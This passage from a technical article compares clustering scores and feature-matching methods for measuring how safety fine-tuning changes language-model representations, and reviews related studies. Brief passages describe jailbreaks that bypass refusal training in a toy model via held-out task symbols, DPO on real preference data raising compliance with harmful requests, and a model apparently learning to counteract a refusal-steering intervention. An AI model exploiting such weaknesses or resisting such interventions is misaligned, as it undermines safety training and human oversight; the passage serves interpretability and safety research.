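$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{12 - 9.55}{25.5 - 9.55} = 0.15$$

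The other family of scores comes from information theory. The entropy of a grouping is the uncertainty, in bits, about which group a randomly chosen item belongs to. It is calculated as $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of items in group $k$. Two equal groups have an entropy of 1 bit, and four equal groups have 2 bits. The mutual information $I$ is how much learning an item's group in one model reduces the uncertainty about its group in the other.

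Normalised mutual information (NMI) divides $I$ by an upper bound, often the average of the two entropies, so that identical groupings score 1. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) also subtracts the value expected by chance, as the ARI does:

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I}{\bar H}, \qquad \mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I - \mathbb{E}[I]}{\bar H - \mathbb{E}[I]}$$

Here $\bar H$ is the average entropy. In the first outcome, $I$ is 1 bit and $\bar H$ is 1.5 bits, so the NMI is 0.67. Shuffling would give an $I$ of 0.25 bits on average, which lowers the AMI to 0.60.

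Variation of information (VI) is a distance, so identical groupings score 0. Writing "chat" for the tuned model,

$$\mathrm{VI} = H(\text{chat} \mid \text{base}) + H(\text{base} \mid \text{chat})$$

The first term is the uncertainty about a prompt's group in the tuned model when its group in the base model is known. The second term is the reverse. In the first outcome, a prompt in the base model's chemistry group is equally likely to be in either of two groups in the tuned model, so the first term is 1 bit. A prompt's group in the tuned model determines its group in the base model, so the second term is 0 and the VI is 1 bit.

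In the second outcome, the first term is again 1 bit. The second term is 0.5 bits, because half the prompts are now in a pooled group that doesn't identify their topic, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty about each. The VI is therefore 1.5 bits.

The table below adds a third outcome, in which the tuned model ignores topic and sorts the prompts only by harm.

| Score | Each topic splits by harm (3, 3, 3, 3) | Harmful prompts pool (3, 3, 6) | Harm replaces topic (6, 6) |
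|---|---|---|---|
| Rand index | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| ARI | 0.42 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| NMI | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0 |
| AMI | 0.60 | 0.31 | −0.07 |
| $H(\text{chat} \mid \text{base})$, bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $H(\text{base} \mid \text{chat})$, bits | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| VI, bits | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The two terms of VI are more useful separately than as a sum. $H(\text{chat} \mid \text{base})$ is the same in every column because the tuned model always distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts and the base grouping doesn't. The columns differ in how much of the base grouping is lost, which $H(\text{base} \mid \text{chat})$ measures. This term is zero for a pure split, since each new group lies wholly inside an old one.

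The ARI doesn't separate these two kinds of change. The pure split scores only 0.42, although anyone with the tuned grouping could reconstruct the base grouping without error.

Wade and Ghahramani (2019), in *Bayesian cluster analysis*, give a geometric version of the same point. VI satisfies the triangle inequality, and the distance between two groupings is the sum of their distances to their common refinement, in which two items share a group only if they do in both groupings. For the pooled outcome, the common refinement is the four groups of 3. The base grouping is 1 bit away from it and the pooled grouping is 0.5 bits away. In a pure split, the tuned grouping is itself the common refinement, so the tuned grouping's distance is zero.

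They also compare VI with a distance built from the Rand index, and find that the Rand distance oddly favors splitting. In the 12-prompt example, the two topic groups agree with a single group of 12 on 30 of the 66 pairs, but agree with 12 groups of one prompt each on 36 pairs. Separating all the prompts is therefore a smaller change under the Rand index than merging the two topics. Under VI, the merger is 1 bit and the complete separation is 2.58 bits, which seems more sensible.

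VI also depends only on proportions. With ten times as many prompts in the same proportions, VI stays at 1 bit for the split and 1.5 bits for the pooled outcome, while the ARI rises to 0.49 and 0.24. ARI values from small prompt sets of different sizes may therefore not be directly comparable.

### What counts as chance

An adjusted score depends on its null model, the assumption about what random groupings look like. The usual ARI keeps the number and sizes of the groups fixed and shuffles the items among them. Sundqvist, Chiquet and Rigaill (2020), in *Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index*, object that no clustering algorithm fixes the group sizes in advance. They add that the assumption treats the items as a complete population, so the score supports no inference beyond them. That is a limitation here because the question concerns harmful requests in general, not just the 500 collected. Their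 alternative treats the items as a sample and lets the group sizes vary. The correction can be large for small samples but practically disappears for large ones.

*The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) considers looser null models, under which a larger sample doesn't remove the problem. One keeps the number of groups but allows any sizes. Another draws from all possible groupings of the items. For the 12 prompts, the first null model raises the scores only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.45 for the pure split and from 0.15 to 0.18 for the pooled outcome. The second lowers them to −0.01 and −0.51.

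The drop occurs because 12 items can be grouped in 4,213,597 ways, and most of these groupings consist of several small groups. Two such groupings agree on about 73% of pairs simply because they keep most pairs apart, and the pure split does no better. This standard seems too harsh for comparing a model with its own fine-tuned copy, but it shows that "better than chance" has no fixed meaning.

The choice of null model can also change which groupings look most alike. Gates and Ahn made four groupings of 20 items: one with four equal groups, a copy of it with one item moved, one with ten equal groups, and one with ten unequal groups. The six possible pairs ranked differently by adjusted Rand index depending on the null model. Raw mutual information was higher for the two groupings with ten groups than for the two that differed by a single item, because it tends to rise with the number of groups.

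A similar problem appeared in real data. Across 35 sets of gene measurements from cancer research, there were seven cases where the clustering scored better than chance on the usual ARI but worse than chance under the model with a fixed number of groups. In some of these cases, the usual ARI was above 0.4.

Gates and Ahn recommend choosing the null model according to what the clustering algorithm fixes. K-means, for example, fixes the number of groups. If both groupings come from clustering, as with a base and a tuned model, the null model should vary both. If one is a fixed set of labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless", the null model should vary only the other. Density peaks clustering fixes neither the number of groups nor their sizes, so none of these null models fits it perfectly. I would trust a ranking of layers or checkpoints by how much tuning changed them only if it holds under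 more than one null model.

### Groups that overlap

All of these scores require each item to belong to exactly one group. That is awkward for dictionary features, since a feature for apologies may belong with both refusals and customer-service replies. *On comparing clusterings* (Gates, Wood and colleagues, 2017) proposes element-centric similarity, which allows such overlaps. For each item, a random walk moves from the item to one of its groups, then to a member of that group, and so on, with a 10% chance at each step of returning to the starting item. The long-run share of visits to each other item measures how closely the two are grouped. Comparing these shares between the two groupings gives a score for each item, and the overall score is the average over items.

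For a strict partition, the walk has a simple solution. If an item's group has $a$ members in one model and $b$ in the other, and the two groups share $n$ members, the item scores $n/\max(a, b)$.

The scores for single items help find which prompts or features are grouped with different items in the two models. The average is less helpful here because it can't distinguish a clean split from the complete replacement of topic by harm. In all three outcomes for the 12 prompts, each prompt's groups in the two models have 3 members in common, counting the prompt itself, and the larger group has 6. Every prompt therefore scores 0.5, and so does the whole comparison.

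It also has no correction for chance, and two random divisions into sixes would score about 0.55. Gates and colleagues regard a score above zero for shuffled groups as a virtue, because the number and sizes of the groups still match. Measuring what tuning changed requires comparing the score with the one for shuffled groupings. The Omega index, which extends the ARI to overlapping groups, includes a correction for chance.

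### The same direction, a different grouping

The more serious limitation applies whichever score is used. For example, the 12 prompts could lie in a plane, with topic at +2 or −2 on the first axis, harm at +1 or −1 on the second, and three prompts at each of the four corners. K-means with $k = 2$ searches for the two groups with the smallest total squared distance from the prompts to their group's centre.

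If it groups by topic, each prompt is 1 unit from its group's centre, and the total squared distance is $12 \times 1^2 = 12$. If it groups by harm, each prompt is 2 units away, and the total is $12 \times 2^2 = 48$. It therefore groups by topic, which gives the smaller total.

Now suppose that tuning multiplies the harm axis by 4 and changes nothing else. Grouping by topic now costs $12 \times 4^2 = 192$, while grouping by harm still costs 48, so the algorithm groups by harm. This is the third column of the table. Each cell of the contingency table holds 3 prompts, so $S = 12$, $A = B = 30$ and $E = 900/66 = 13.64$, and

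$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{12 - 13.64}{30 - 13.64} = -0.10$$

An ARI of −0.10 is the lowest possible for two divisions of 12 items into groups of six. Yet both axes existed before tuning, which only made one of them longer, so the change is pure reweighting. It is also abrupt, because multiplying the harm axis by 1.9 would leave the groups as they were, with an ARI of 1, and multiplying it by 2.1 would give −0.10.

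The opposite error is just as easy to produce. In this example, tuning leaves the first two axes unchanged and adds a third, on which harmful prompts sit at +0.5 and harmless ones at −0.5. We assume the base model never uses this axis on any text, so the direction is new by any reasonable definition. The within-group sum of squares is now $12 \times (1^2 + 0.5^2) = 15$ for grouping by topic and still 48 for grouping by harm. The groups stay the same, so the ARI is 1 and the VI is 0.

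The scores can show whether the two models sort these items alike at this resolution, and how much of the base model's grouping remains after tuning. They can't show whether tuning created a direction, however low or high they are.

### Checks worth running

Repeating the clustering with several random seeds within each model shows how much disagreement comes from the algorithm alone. In the plane above, k-means with $k = 3$ has two equally good solutions for the base model. It can split chemistry by harm and leave computing whole, or split computing by harm and leave chemistry whole. Two runs that reach different solutions have an ARI of only 0.37, so a score of 0.37 between the base and tuned models at that setting would not be evidence of a change. Averaging the element-centric scores over many runs also shows which items keep switching groups. When Gates and colleagues did this with images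 of handwritten digits, some 3s and 8s had no stable group.

A resolution sweep repeats the comparison over a range of resolutions, which reveals the stretched harm axis. At $k = 4$, both models give the same four corners and the ARI is 1, so the base model must already have distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. A score that is low at one resolution and high at a finer one suggests that a different distinction has become dominant. The sweep does not reveal the added third axis, because the groups also match at $k = 4$ in that case.

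A permutation test shuffles the items among one model's groups many times and counts how often the shuffled ARI is at least as high as the real one. There are 924 ways to assign the two topics to the 12 prompts. Of these, 6 (0.6%) score at least 0.42, the ARI of the pure split, and 114 (12%) score at least 0.15, the ARI of the pooled outcome. With so few prompts, the second score could easily be luck. The test keeps the group sizes fixed, as the null model of the ordinary ARI does. It only checks whether the two models agree more than chance would predict, and a fine-tuned copy and its original nearly always will. A copy fine-tuned on harmless data is a better baseline for judging whether safety tuning changed the groups unusually much.

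The most direct check is to stretch the base model's activations along its own harm direction and cluster them again. The harm direction in each model is a difference of means, and the stretch factor is the length of that difference in the tuned model divided by its length in the base model. In the first counterexample the factor is 4, and the stretched activations reproduce the tuned model's grouping exactly, so reweighting an existing direction is enough to explain the regrouping. Scaling every axis to equal variance is a cruder alternative that can magnify thousands of axes carrying almost only noise.

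Even if the two models match perfectly after rescaling, tuning may have added a new axis instead of stretching the harm axis. Suppose that tuning keeps the harm axis at ±1 and adds an axis on which harmful prompts sit at +3.87 and harmless prompts at −3.87. Since $1^2 + 3.87^2$ is 16 (to rounding), harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart as in the model whose harm axis grew to ±4, and all other distances between prompts match too.

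K-means and density peaks use only distances, so they give identical groups for these two models at every resolution, and no score computed from those groups can distinguish the models. But the models differ in the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Its cosine similarity with the base model's harm direction is 1 in the stretched model and 0.25 in the other.

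## What grouping comparisons have found in fine-tuned models

Most published studies that group items inside fine-tuned models score each grouping against labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", rather than against the base model's grouping. None of the four studies below reports an ARI or VI between a base model and its safety-tuned version, though two measure something close to it.

### Safe and unsafe prompts move apart

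In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built a toy version of safety training so that they could control all the data. Each prompt in their artificial language has two task symbols followed by 15 to 25 text symbols. Each task symbol stands for an operation that replaces every text symbol with another. The task symbols are like the word "design" and the text symbols are like "bicycle" or "bomb", and only the combination of the two can make a prompt unsafe.

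They first trained a three-million-parameter transformer to carry out the operations. They then taught it to answer unsafe combinations with a "null" symbol, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning, which also directly penalises the unwanted answer. To check the results on real models, they compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions on 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions of the same simple form.

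Their separation measure starts from the average activation for safe prompts, $\mu_S$, and for unsafe prompts, $\mu_U$, at the neurons of one MLP. For each prompt $x$ with activation $a(x)$, it is

$$\tau(x) = \lVert a(x) - \mu_U \rVert - \lVert a(x) - \mu_S \rVert$$

The value of $\tau$ is positive if the prompt lies closer to the safe average and negative if it lies closer to the unsafe one. The separation is the average of $\tau$ over safe prompts minus its average over unsafe prompts.

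Suppose the first axis of a plane is topic and the second is harm. The average safe prompt is at (0, −1), the average unsafe prompt is at (0, 1), and one particular safe prompt is at (2, −1). That prompt is 2.83 from the unsafe average and 2 from the safe one, so $\tau$, the difference, is 0.83. If the other prompts are placed symmetrically, the separation is 1.66. Stretching the harm axis fourfold would raise the separation to 12.5, as would adding a new axis that moves the two groups equally far apart.

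In the toy model, the separation was largest in the deeper layers, and DPO and unlearning increased it more than supervised fine-tuning did. Jain and colleagues also found separate clusters for safe and unsafe prompts in the Llama chat models, but not in the pretrained Llama-2 7B.

Since $\tau$ uses the labels, it can't show that a clustering algorithm would find the same groups. For the toy model, they therefore also ran k-means with two groups and counted how often the groups matched the labels. In the later layers, k-means recovered the safe and unsafe prompts, more reliably after DPO and unlearning. Harm had become the main division among the activations, but this result doesn't rule out a quiet harm direction in the earlier model. Of the five meanings of "new", the clustering result is relevant only to "quiet before".

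After DPO, the largest singular value of the unsafe cluster's covariance matrix made up 62% of the total, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. Unsafe activations had come to vary mainly along one direction, which fits the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in real chat models.

However, the toy model is probably biased towards showing that safety tuning creates the distinction between safe and unsafe combinations. Its pretraining doesn't depend on which combinations will later count as unsafe, so it gives the model no pressure to represent the distinction before safety tuning. A real base model is trained on a great deal of text about crime, weapons and people declining to help with them. Kissane and colleagues obtained refusals from base models, which suggests that these models already represent at least some of the distinction.

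### What the weight change adds

Jain and colleagues traced the clusters to a small change in the MLP weights. Their measurement concerns the *left* null space of the weights, which contains the outputs that a matrix can't produce. In their summary, however, they describe the change as projecting unsafe inputs into the "null space" of the weights, a term that normally refers to the inputs that a matrix turns into zero.

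In the toy model, the first matrix of each MLP, $W$, turns 192 numbers into inputs for 768 neurons. Its outputs can therefore fill at most 192 of the 768 dimensions, and the left null space has at least 576. The test has four steps:

1. Subtract the weights before safety tuning from the weights after it, to get the change $\Delta W$.
2. Find the main output directions of the old $W$ by singular value decomposition, keeping enough of them to cover 99% of its squared singular values.
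3. Decompose $\Delta W$ in the same way. This gives pairs of directions, so that any input with a component along $v_i$ adds an output along $u_i$, multiplied by a strength $\sigma_i$.
4. For each $u_i$, compute the sine of its angle to the space of old outputs. A sine of 0 means that $W$ could already produce this output, and a sine of 1 means that it could produce no part of it.

As a small example, let $W$ turn an input $(p, q)$ into $(p, q, 0)$, and let $\Delta W$ add $(0, 0, q/2)$. A safe prompt with input (1, 0) gives (1, 0, 0) both before and after tuning. An unsafe prompt with input (1, 1) gives (1, 1, 0) before tuning and (1, 1, 0.5) after. The old matrix could not have produced this second output from any input, because its third entry was always 0.

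In the toy model, the output directions of the safety updates lay largely outside the old output space, more so than in a control model that had received only ordinary instruction training. Unsafe prompts had large components along the first few input directions $v_i$, while safe prompts had almost none, so the update had almost no effect on safe prompts.

The control is essential because even a random direction usually has a high sine. In 768 dimensions, the typical sine between a random direction and a 192-dimensional space is $\sqrt{576/768} = 0.87$. In Llama-2 7B, where the corresponding matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 11,008, the figure is about 0.79. Jain and colleagues found that most of the chat model's update also lay outside the old output space, but this is weak evidence without a control. Meta never released a Llama-2 with instruction tuning and no safety tuning, so the comparison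 had to start from the pretrained model.

This is the only result here that bears on the "outside the span" meaning of "new", but it concerns the outputs of a single matrix. The neurons apply a nonlinear function to those outputs, which can spread them over all 768 dimensions even with the old weights. The old model's neuron activations may therefore have reached directions that $W$ can't output.

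Evidence from the input side suggests that fine-tuning reweights distinctions the model already makes. In the small example, $q$ already distinguished the unsafe prompt before $\Delta W$ acted on it, and the update gave that distinction a new effect. In the trained models, it's less clear whether the distinction existed before tuning, since tuning also changed the earlier layers that supply the input.

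Jain and colleagues also compared the activations of Llama-2 7B and its chat version directly. They took the main directions of the chat model's activations on one set of prompts and measured their angles to the space of the base model's activations on the same prompts. The angles were larger for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, and grew with depth. With only a few hundred prompts, some of the angle would appear after any fine-tune. The difference between safe and unsafe prompts is more informative. It suggests chat tuning changed how the model handles unsafe prompts more than how it handles safe ones. The comparison doesn't establish that the base model never used those directions on other text.

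Adding more than the full $\Delta W$ to the toy model's weights made the supervised version more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal training) without harming its answers to safe prompts. This supports the link between the weight change and refusal.

The unsafe cluster evidently contained prompts that resembled the safety training data, rather than all prompts that were unsafe by the rules of the language. The jailbreaks used two task symbols that never appeared in safety tuning, although each did the same thing as a symbol that did. With the higher learning rate, the DPO model gave the null answer to 99.6% of ordinary unsafe prompts, but when a prompt used one of the held-out symbols, it carried out the task with 96.1% accuracy. Activations for successful jailbreaks lay near those for safe prompts, and $\Delta W$ had little effect on them.

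### Regrouping without changing a weight

Doimo and colleagues studied fine-tuning for a task, not for safety, but their results help interpret a changed partition. They applied density-peak clustering to the 9,181 MMLU questions in three conditions: the question alone, the question preceded by up to five solved examples, and the question alone in a model fine-tuned on similar questions. At each layer, they computed the ARI between the clusters and two sets of labels, the 57 subjects and the four answer letters.

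| Highest or typical ARI | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects, early layers, five examples | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Answers, late layers, five examples | below 0.05 | 0.35 to 0.40 | below 0.05 |
| Answers, late layers, fine-tuned | about 0.25 | about 0.45 | about 0.20 |

Without examples in the prompt, the ARI between clusters and subjects stayed below 0.27 in all three models. Five examples raised it to 0.82 in Llama 3 8B, where 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4 drew more than 80% of their members from one subject. The weights were the same in both conditions, so changing only the text before the questions can greatly change how a model groups them. A chat template also changes that text, so researchers who find a large difference between a base model's groups and a chat model's should first rule out the template as the cause.

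Fine-tuning mainly affected the later layers. Between layers 20 and 30 of the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a few large clusters held more than 70% of the questions, and in each of them over 90% of the questions shared an answer letter. With five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, a single cluster held 70% of the questions in the last layers. Doimo and colleagues had deliberately fine-tuned the models to about the same accuracy as they reached with five examples. The answer was available to the model in both conditions, but the activations were grouped by answer only after fine-tuning.

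The clustering can at best provide evidence about "quiet before", because density peaks appear when activations move well away from the boundary between two answers, and activations can be on the correct side of that boundary without forming a peak. The density estimates for the fine-tuned model may also be unreliable. According to work that Doimo and colleagues cite, such estimates are reliable up to roughly 15 to 20 dimensions, and the intrinsic dimension of the fine-tuned model's activations reached 21.

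Neighbourhood overlap is the closest of their measures to a direct before-and-after score. It takes each question's $k$ nearest neighbours in the original model and in the fine-tuned one, and computes the share that appear in both lists. The average over all questions is 1 if fine-tuning left every neighbourhood intact. The measure requires no labels or clusters, only the same items in both models.

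In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the overlap between a question's neighbours in the original and fine-tuned models fell from 0.5 to about 0.3 between layers 13 and 17. In Llama 3 70B, it fell from 0.6 to 0.4 after layer 33. In the first half of the network, the original and fine-tuned models had similar numbers of clusters and matched the questions' subjects about equally well, but half of a typical question's neighbours had already changed at layer 13. Two models can therefore match a set of labels equally well while grouping the individual items quite differently.

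Existing software could run this measurement on a base model and its safety-tuned version, using harmful and harmless prompts. Like any score based on distances, the result would still change if fine-tuning only stretched an axis the base model already had. The measurement would also need a harmless fine-tune for comparison, which Doimo and colleagues didn't include.

### What a score of zero can establish

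*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) grouped 53 cognitive skills, such as working memory, planning and empathy, by the parts of the model they depend on. The models were Llama-2, its chat version and Vicuna, another chat model built on Llama.

Researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 label the skills needed for questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. For each dataset, they then pruned the model by removing the weights that mattered least for its questions, and recorded how much remained of each weight matrix, which they call a module. They combined these records with the skill labels to link every skill to every module. Two skills are closely connected if they depend on the same modules. The researchers then divided the resulting network into communities with the Louvain algorithm, a predecessor of the Leiden algorithm.

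These communities did not match the four psychological categories to which researchers assign the skills: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. Across all three models, two pruning methods and a range of pruning levels, the ARI ranged from −0.05 to 0.08 and the adjusted mutual information from −0.05 to 0.10.

A near-zero score is informative because both measures correct for chance. The four categories contain 16, 17, 12 and 8 skills, so 350 of the 1,378 possible pairs of skills fall within a category. If the communities were the same sizes as the categories but unrelated to them, the two groupings would agree on about 62% of pairs, mostly pairs that both groupings separate. The corrected score would then be 0, although the uncorrected Rand index of 0.62 might look like moderate agreement.

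Bhandari and colleagues also grouped the modules and found that the communities had statistically distinct mixtures of skills, so a lack of structure in the network doesn't explain the result. But these mixtures didn't match the human categories, and a fine-tuning experiment was consistent with that mismatch. Training only the modules in the community that best matched a dataset gave no higher accuracy than training a similar random selection, and training all the modules worked best.

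The score of zero is not conclusive, because errors in ChatGPT's labels would lower the score even if the model's internal structure did match the categories. Skills that often occur in the same datasets also become connected regardless of the model's internal structure.

Llama-2 and Llama-2-Chat both score near zero, so chat tuning did not align the skill communities with the human categories. The result is of limited use for measuring what safety tuning changes, because two groupings that are both unrelated to the same categories may be identical to each other or completely different, and the two cases can't be distinguished from these scores.

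The module communities could be compared directly, because each weight matrix has a counterpart in the other model. Bhandari and colleagues partitioned the modules of both Llama-2 and its chat version, and accounted for the algorithm's randomness by running it 100 times and grouping modules that often landed together. An ARI between the two partitions would be easy to compute, but probably too high, since both networks use the same table of skills and datasets. It also wouldn't detect new directions, because a module is a whole weight matrix and handles thousands of directions at once.

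### Keeping the groups fixed

The last study avoids comparing partitions by using one partition throughout. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model will learn from a set of preference data, and whether one can find this out before training on it. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, with supervision, on Dolci, the open post-training data for Olmo 3. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the resulting model.

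Individual features were often too specific, so they grouped them. For every pair of features $g$ and $h$, they recorded whether each was active on a text sample and computed the mutual information, normalised by the two entropies:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MI}}(g,h) = \frac{\mathrm{MI}(g,h)}{\sqrt{H_g H_h}}$$

They linked the top 1% of pairs, ran the Leiden algorithm on the resulting graph and discarded communities with fewer than four features. This left 814 communities. They kept these unchanged for the rest of this analysis and excluded all other features.

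The next step used 259,842 preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A feature scores +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. A community's score is the average of its features' scores. For example, if six of a community's ten features pass the threshold only in the chosen response and one passes it only in the rejected response, the community's score is +0.5.

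To find where in the data each preference occurred, Bhalla and colleagues also grouped the pairs into 512 clusters by the total activity of each community in both responses. They ignored which response was chosen so that the result would not be circular. A pair that favours a refusal and a pair that favours a harmful answer can therefore fall into the same cluster, and one can count which kind is more common there. They kept only effects that had the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

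To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues compared the model's responses before and after DPO on the same data. The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes across communities ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version, which used different feature clusters to predict changes for particular kinds of prompt, reached an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of those prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data.

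As predicted, Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters complied with harmful requests more often after DPO than before it. The prediction was based on the Dolci preference data, which contains many pairs in which the chosen response complies with an unsafe request. The result qualifies the finding by Jain and colleagues that DPO separated safe from unsafe prompts more strongly than supervised fine-tuning did, because their preference pairs always favoured the null answer to an unsafe prompt. With real data, DPO can undo some of the earlier safety training, so comparing the base model with the final release may understate what supervised fine-tuning added.

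Because the dictionary comes from the model before DPO, this design can detect only existing features becoming more or less active, or active on different inputs. The $R^2$ of 0.9 is impressive as a prediction, but it measures agreement about the changes that the communities can represent, not how much of the model's internal change they cover. The two models also wrote different responses, and a refusal feature will be more active on text that contains more refusals even if the network processing it is the same.

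Another experiment by Bhalla and colleagues shows a change that would be hard to see in any grouping of features. They computed a refusal direction in the model before DPO and added it to the activations for chosen responses during training, hoping to strengthen refusal. After training, adding the direction was less effective at making the model refuse. A direction recomputed from the trained model was also less effective, but the drop was smaller. They suspect that the model learned to counteract the intervention because the data still rewarded compliance. If so, the later layers had learned to respond differently to a direction that the model already had, which is the "new readers" case.

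## Matching directions one to one

Researchers can look for directions that a tuned model has and its base model lacks by training a sparse autoencoder on each model, pairing features across the two dictionaries, and counting the unpaired features. An unpaired feature is a candidate for a new direction if it comes from the tuned model, or for a lost direction if it comes from the base model. Features have to be paired by some measure of similarity because their order in each dictionary is arbitrary.

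### Measuring similarity

Decoder cosine compares two features' decoder columns, the directions they add to the rebuilt activation. It makes sense for a base model and its tuned version because the tuned model began as a copy of the base, so a given coordinate still means roughly the same thing in both. Two models trained from scratch don't share coordinates in this way.

Encoder cosine compares the weights that determine when each feature is active. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matched features between layers of Gemma 2 and found that using decoder vectors alone worked about as well as using both decoder and encoder vectors, while using encoder vectors alone worked poorly.

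Cosine similarity ignores length, which suits a search for new directions. Balagansky and colleagues included length because activations grow from layer to layer. They multiplied each decoder vector by the threshold its feature has to pass to become active, which improved their matches across layers. Doing this between a base and a tuned model would be a mistake, because a feature whose threshold rose while its direction stayed the same would match its counterpart less closely, and reweighting would add to the count of new directions.

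Activation correlation does not use the models' weights. One runs both models on the same text, records how active each feature is on every token, and correlates the two records. This works even across architectures. *Towards Universality* (2024) uses it to compare dictionaries for Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

Matching features by decoder cosine and by activation correlation can give different results. Suppose a base feature is active on 100 tokens out of 10,000, all in apologies, and tuning makes it active at the same strength on 300 further tokens in harmful prompts. The direction stays the same, so the decoder cosine is 1, but the correlation between the feature's activations before and after tuning is only 0.49. A researcher who required a correlation of 0.8 would call the tuned feature new, although this is a clear case of reweighting. Computing both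 measures is useful because a high cosine with a low correlation suggests that an old direction has become active on new inputs.

### Four ways to pair features

Take three tuned features and three base features with these decoder cosines:

| | Base 1 | Base 2 | Base 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Tuned 2 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Tuned 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Say that a pair counts as a match if its cosine is at least 0.7.

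- **Best match.** Each tuned feature takes the most similar base feature, even if another has already taken it. Tuned 1 and Tuned 2 both take Base 1, which gives two matches.
- **Mutual nearest neighbour.** A pair counts only if each feature is the other's best match. Base 1 is closest to Tuned 1, so Tuned 2 loses its match and one remains.
- **Greedy pairing.** The highest cosine in the table forms the first pair, then the highest among the features still free, and so on. The pairs are 0.90, 0.30 and 0.20, with a total of 1.40 and one match.
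- **Hungarian assignment.** Every feature gets exactly one partner, and the algorithm chooses the pairing with the highest total. Here that is 0.85, 0.88 and 0.30, a total of 2.03 with two matches.

Tuned 3 stays unmatched under all four rules. Whether Tuned 2 is matched depends on the rule, and greedy pairing would make it a candidate for a new direction even though its cosine with Base 1 is 0.88.

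Formally, Hungarian assignment looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that maximises $\sum_i S_{i,\pi(i)}$, where $S$ is the table of cosines. Trying every pairing would be hopeless for thousands of features. The algorithm instead turns each cosine into a cost by subtracting it from 1, and then uses the fact that every pairing takes exactly one entry from each row and each column. Subtracting a constant from a whole row or column lowers the cost of all pairings equally, so the cheapest pairing stays the cheapest. Subtracting the smallest cost in each row, and then the smallest remaining cost in each column, gives

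$$\begin{pmatrix}0.10&0.15&0.90\\0.12&0.80&0.85\\0.90&0.85&0.70\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0.80\\0&0.63&0.73\\0.20&0.10&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Tuned 2 has only one zero, under Base 1, so the algorithm pairs those two. It then pairs Tuned 1 with Base 2, where Tuned 1 has its other zero, and Tuned 3 with Base 3. This pairing totals zero, and no pairing can total less because no entry is negative. In larger tables the zeros often don't yet allow a complete pairing, so the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until they do.

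Hungarian assignment maximises total similarity rather than the number of matches. If one row has cosines of 0.75 and 0.69 and the next has 0.69 and 0.60, it selects the two 0.69s (1.38 in total, against 1.35). Neither passes the threshold. Greedy pairing would keep the 0.75, which does pass. To maximise the number of matches instead, one can replace each cosine with 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't, then solve the same assignment problem.

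### Two dictionaries of the same model

Matching is complicated because a model has no single correct dictionary. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They ran Hungarian assignment on the encoder vectors and again on the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

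Two dictionaries trained with different seeds on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features. The seed baseline, the share left unmatched between two seeds, was therefore 70%. Dictionaries for the much smaller Pythia 160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42%. Adding more seeds reduced the unmatched share slowly, and with nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of features still appeared in only one.

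Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on the residual stream of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature in one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Roughly half the features reappeared in almost all of them, while 8 to 10% almost never reappeared.

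Two other studies help explain the gap. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries trained on web text with dictionaries trained on text the model had generated. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studied pruning, which compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero, and began by measuring seed stability in the unpruned models. All four studies used a cosine threshold of 0.7.

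| Source | Model | Rule | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Hungarian, encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Hungarian, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Best match, decoder | about 75% |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 | Hungarian, decoder | 52–54% |
| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Hungarian, decoder | 9–11% |
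| Borobia and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B | Mutual nearest neighbour, decoder | 2.7% |

The matching criterion and dictionary size may partly explain the difference between 30% and 75%. Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder vectors to agree, which is easier to satisfy. The Llama dictionaries were also eight times as large, and Paulo and Belrose found in Pythia that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Averaging can't explain the difference, because the mean reappearance rate is the matched share averaged over many pairs of dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues' use of best match matters little, since Hungarian assignment gave them almost exactly the same set of matched features.

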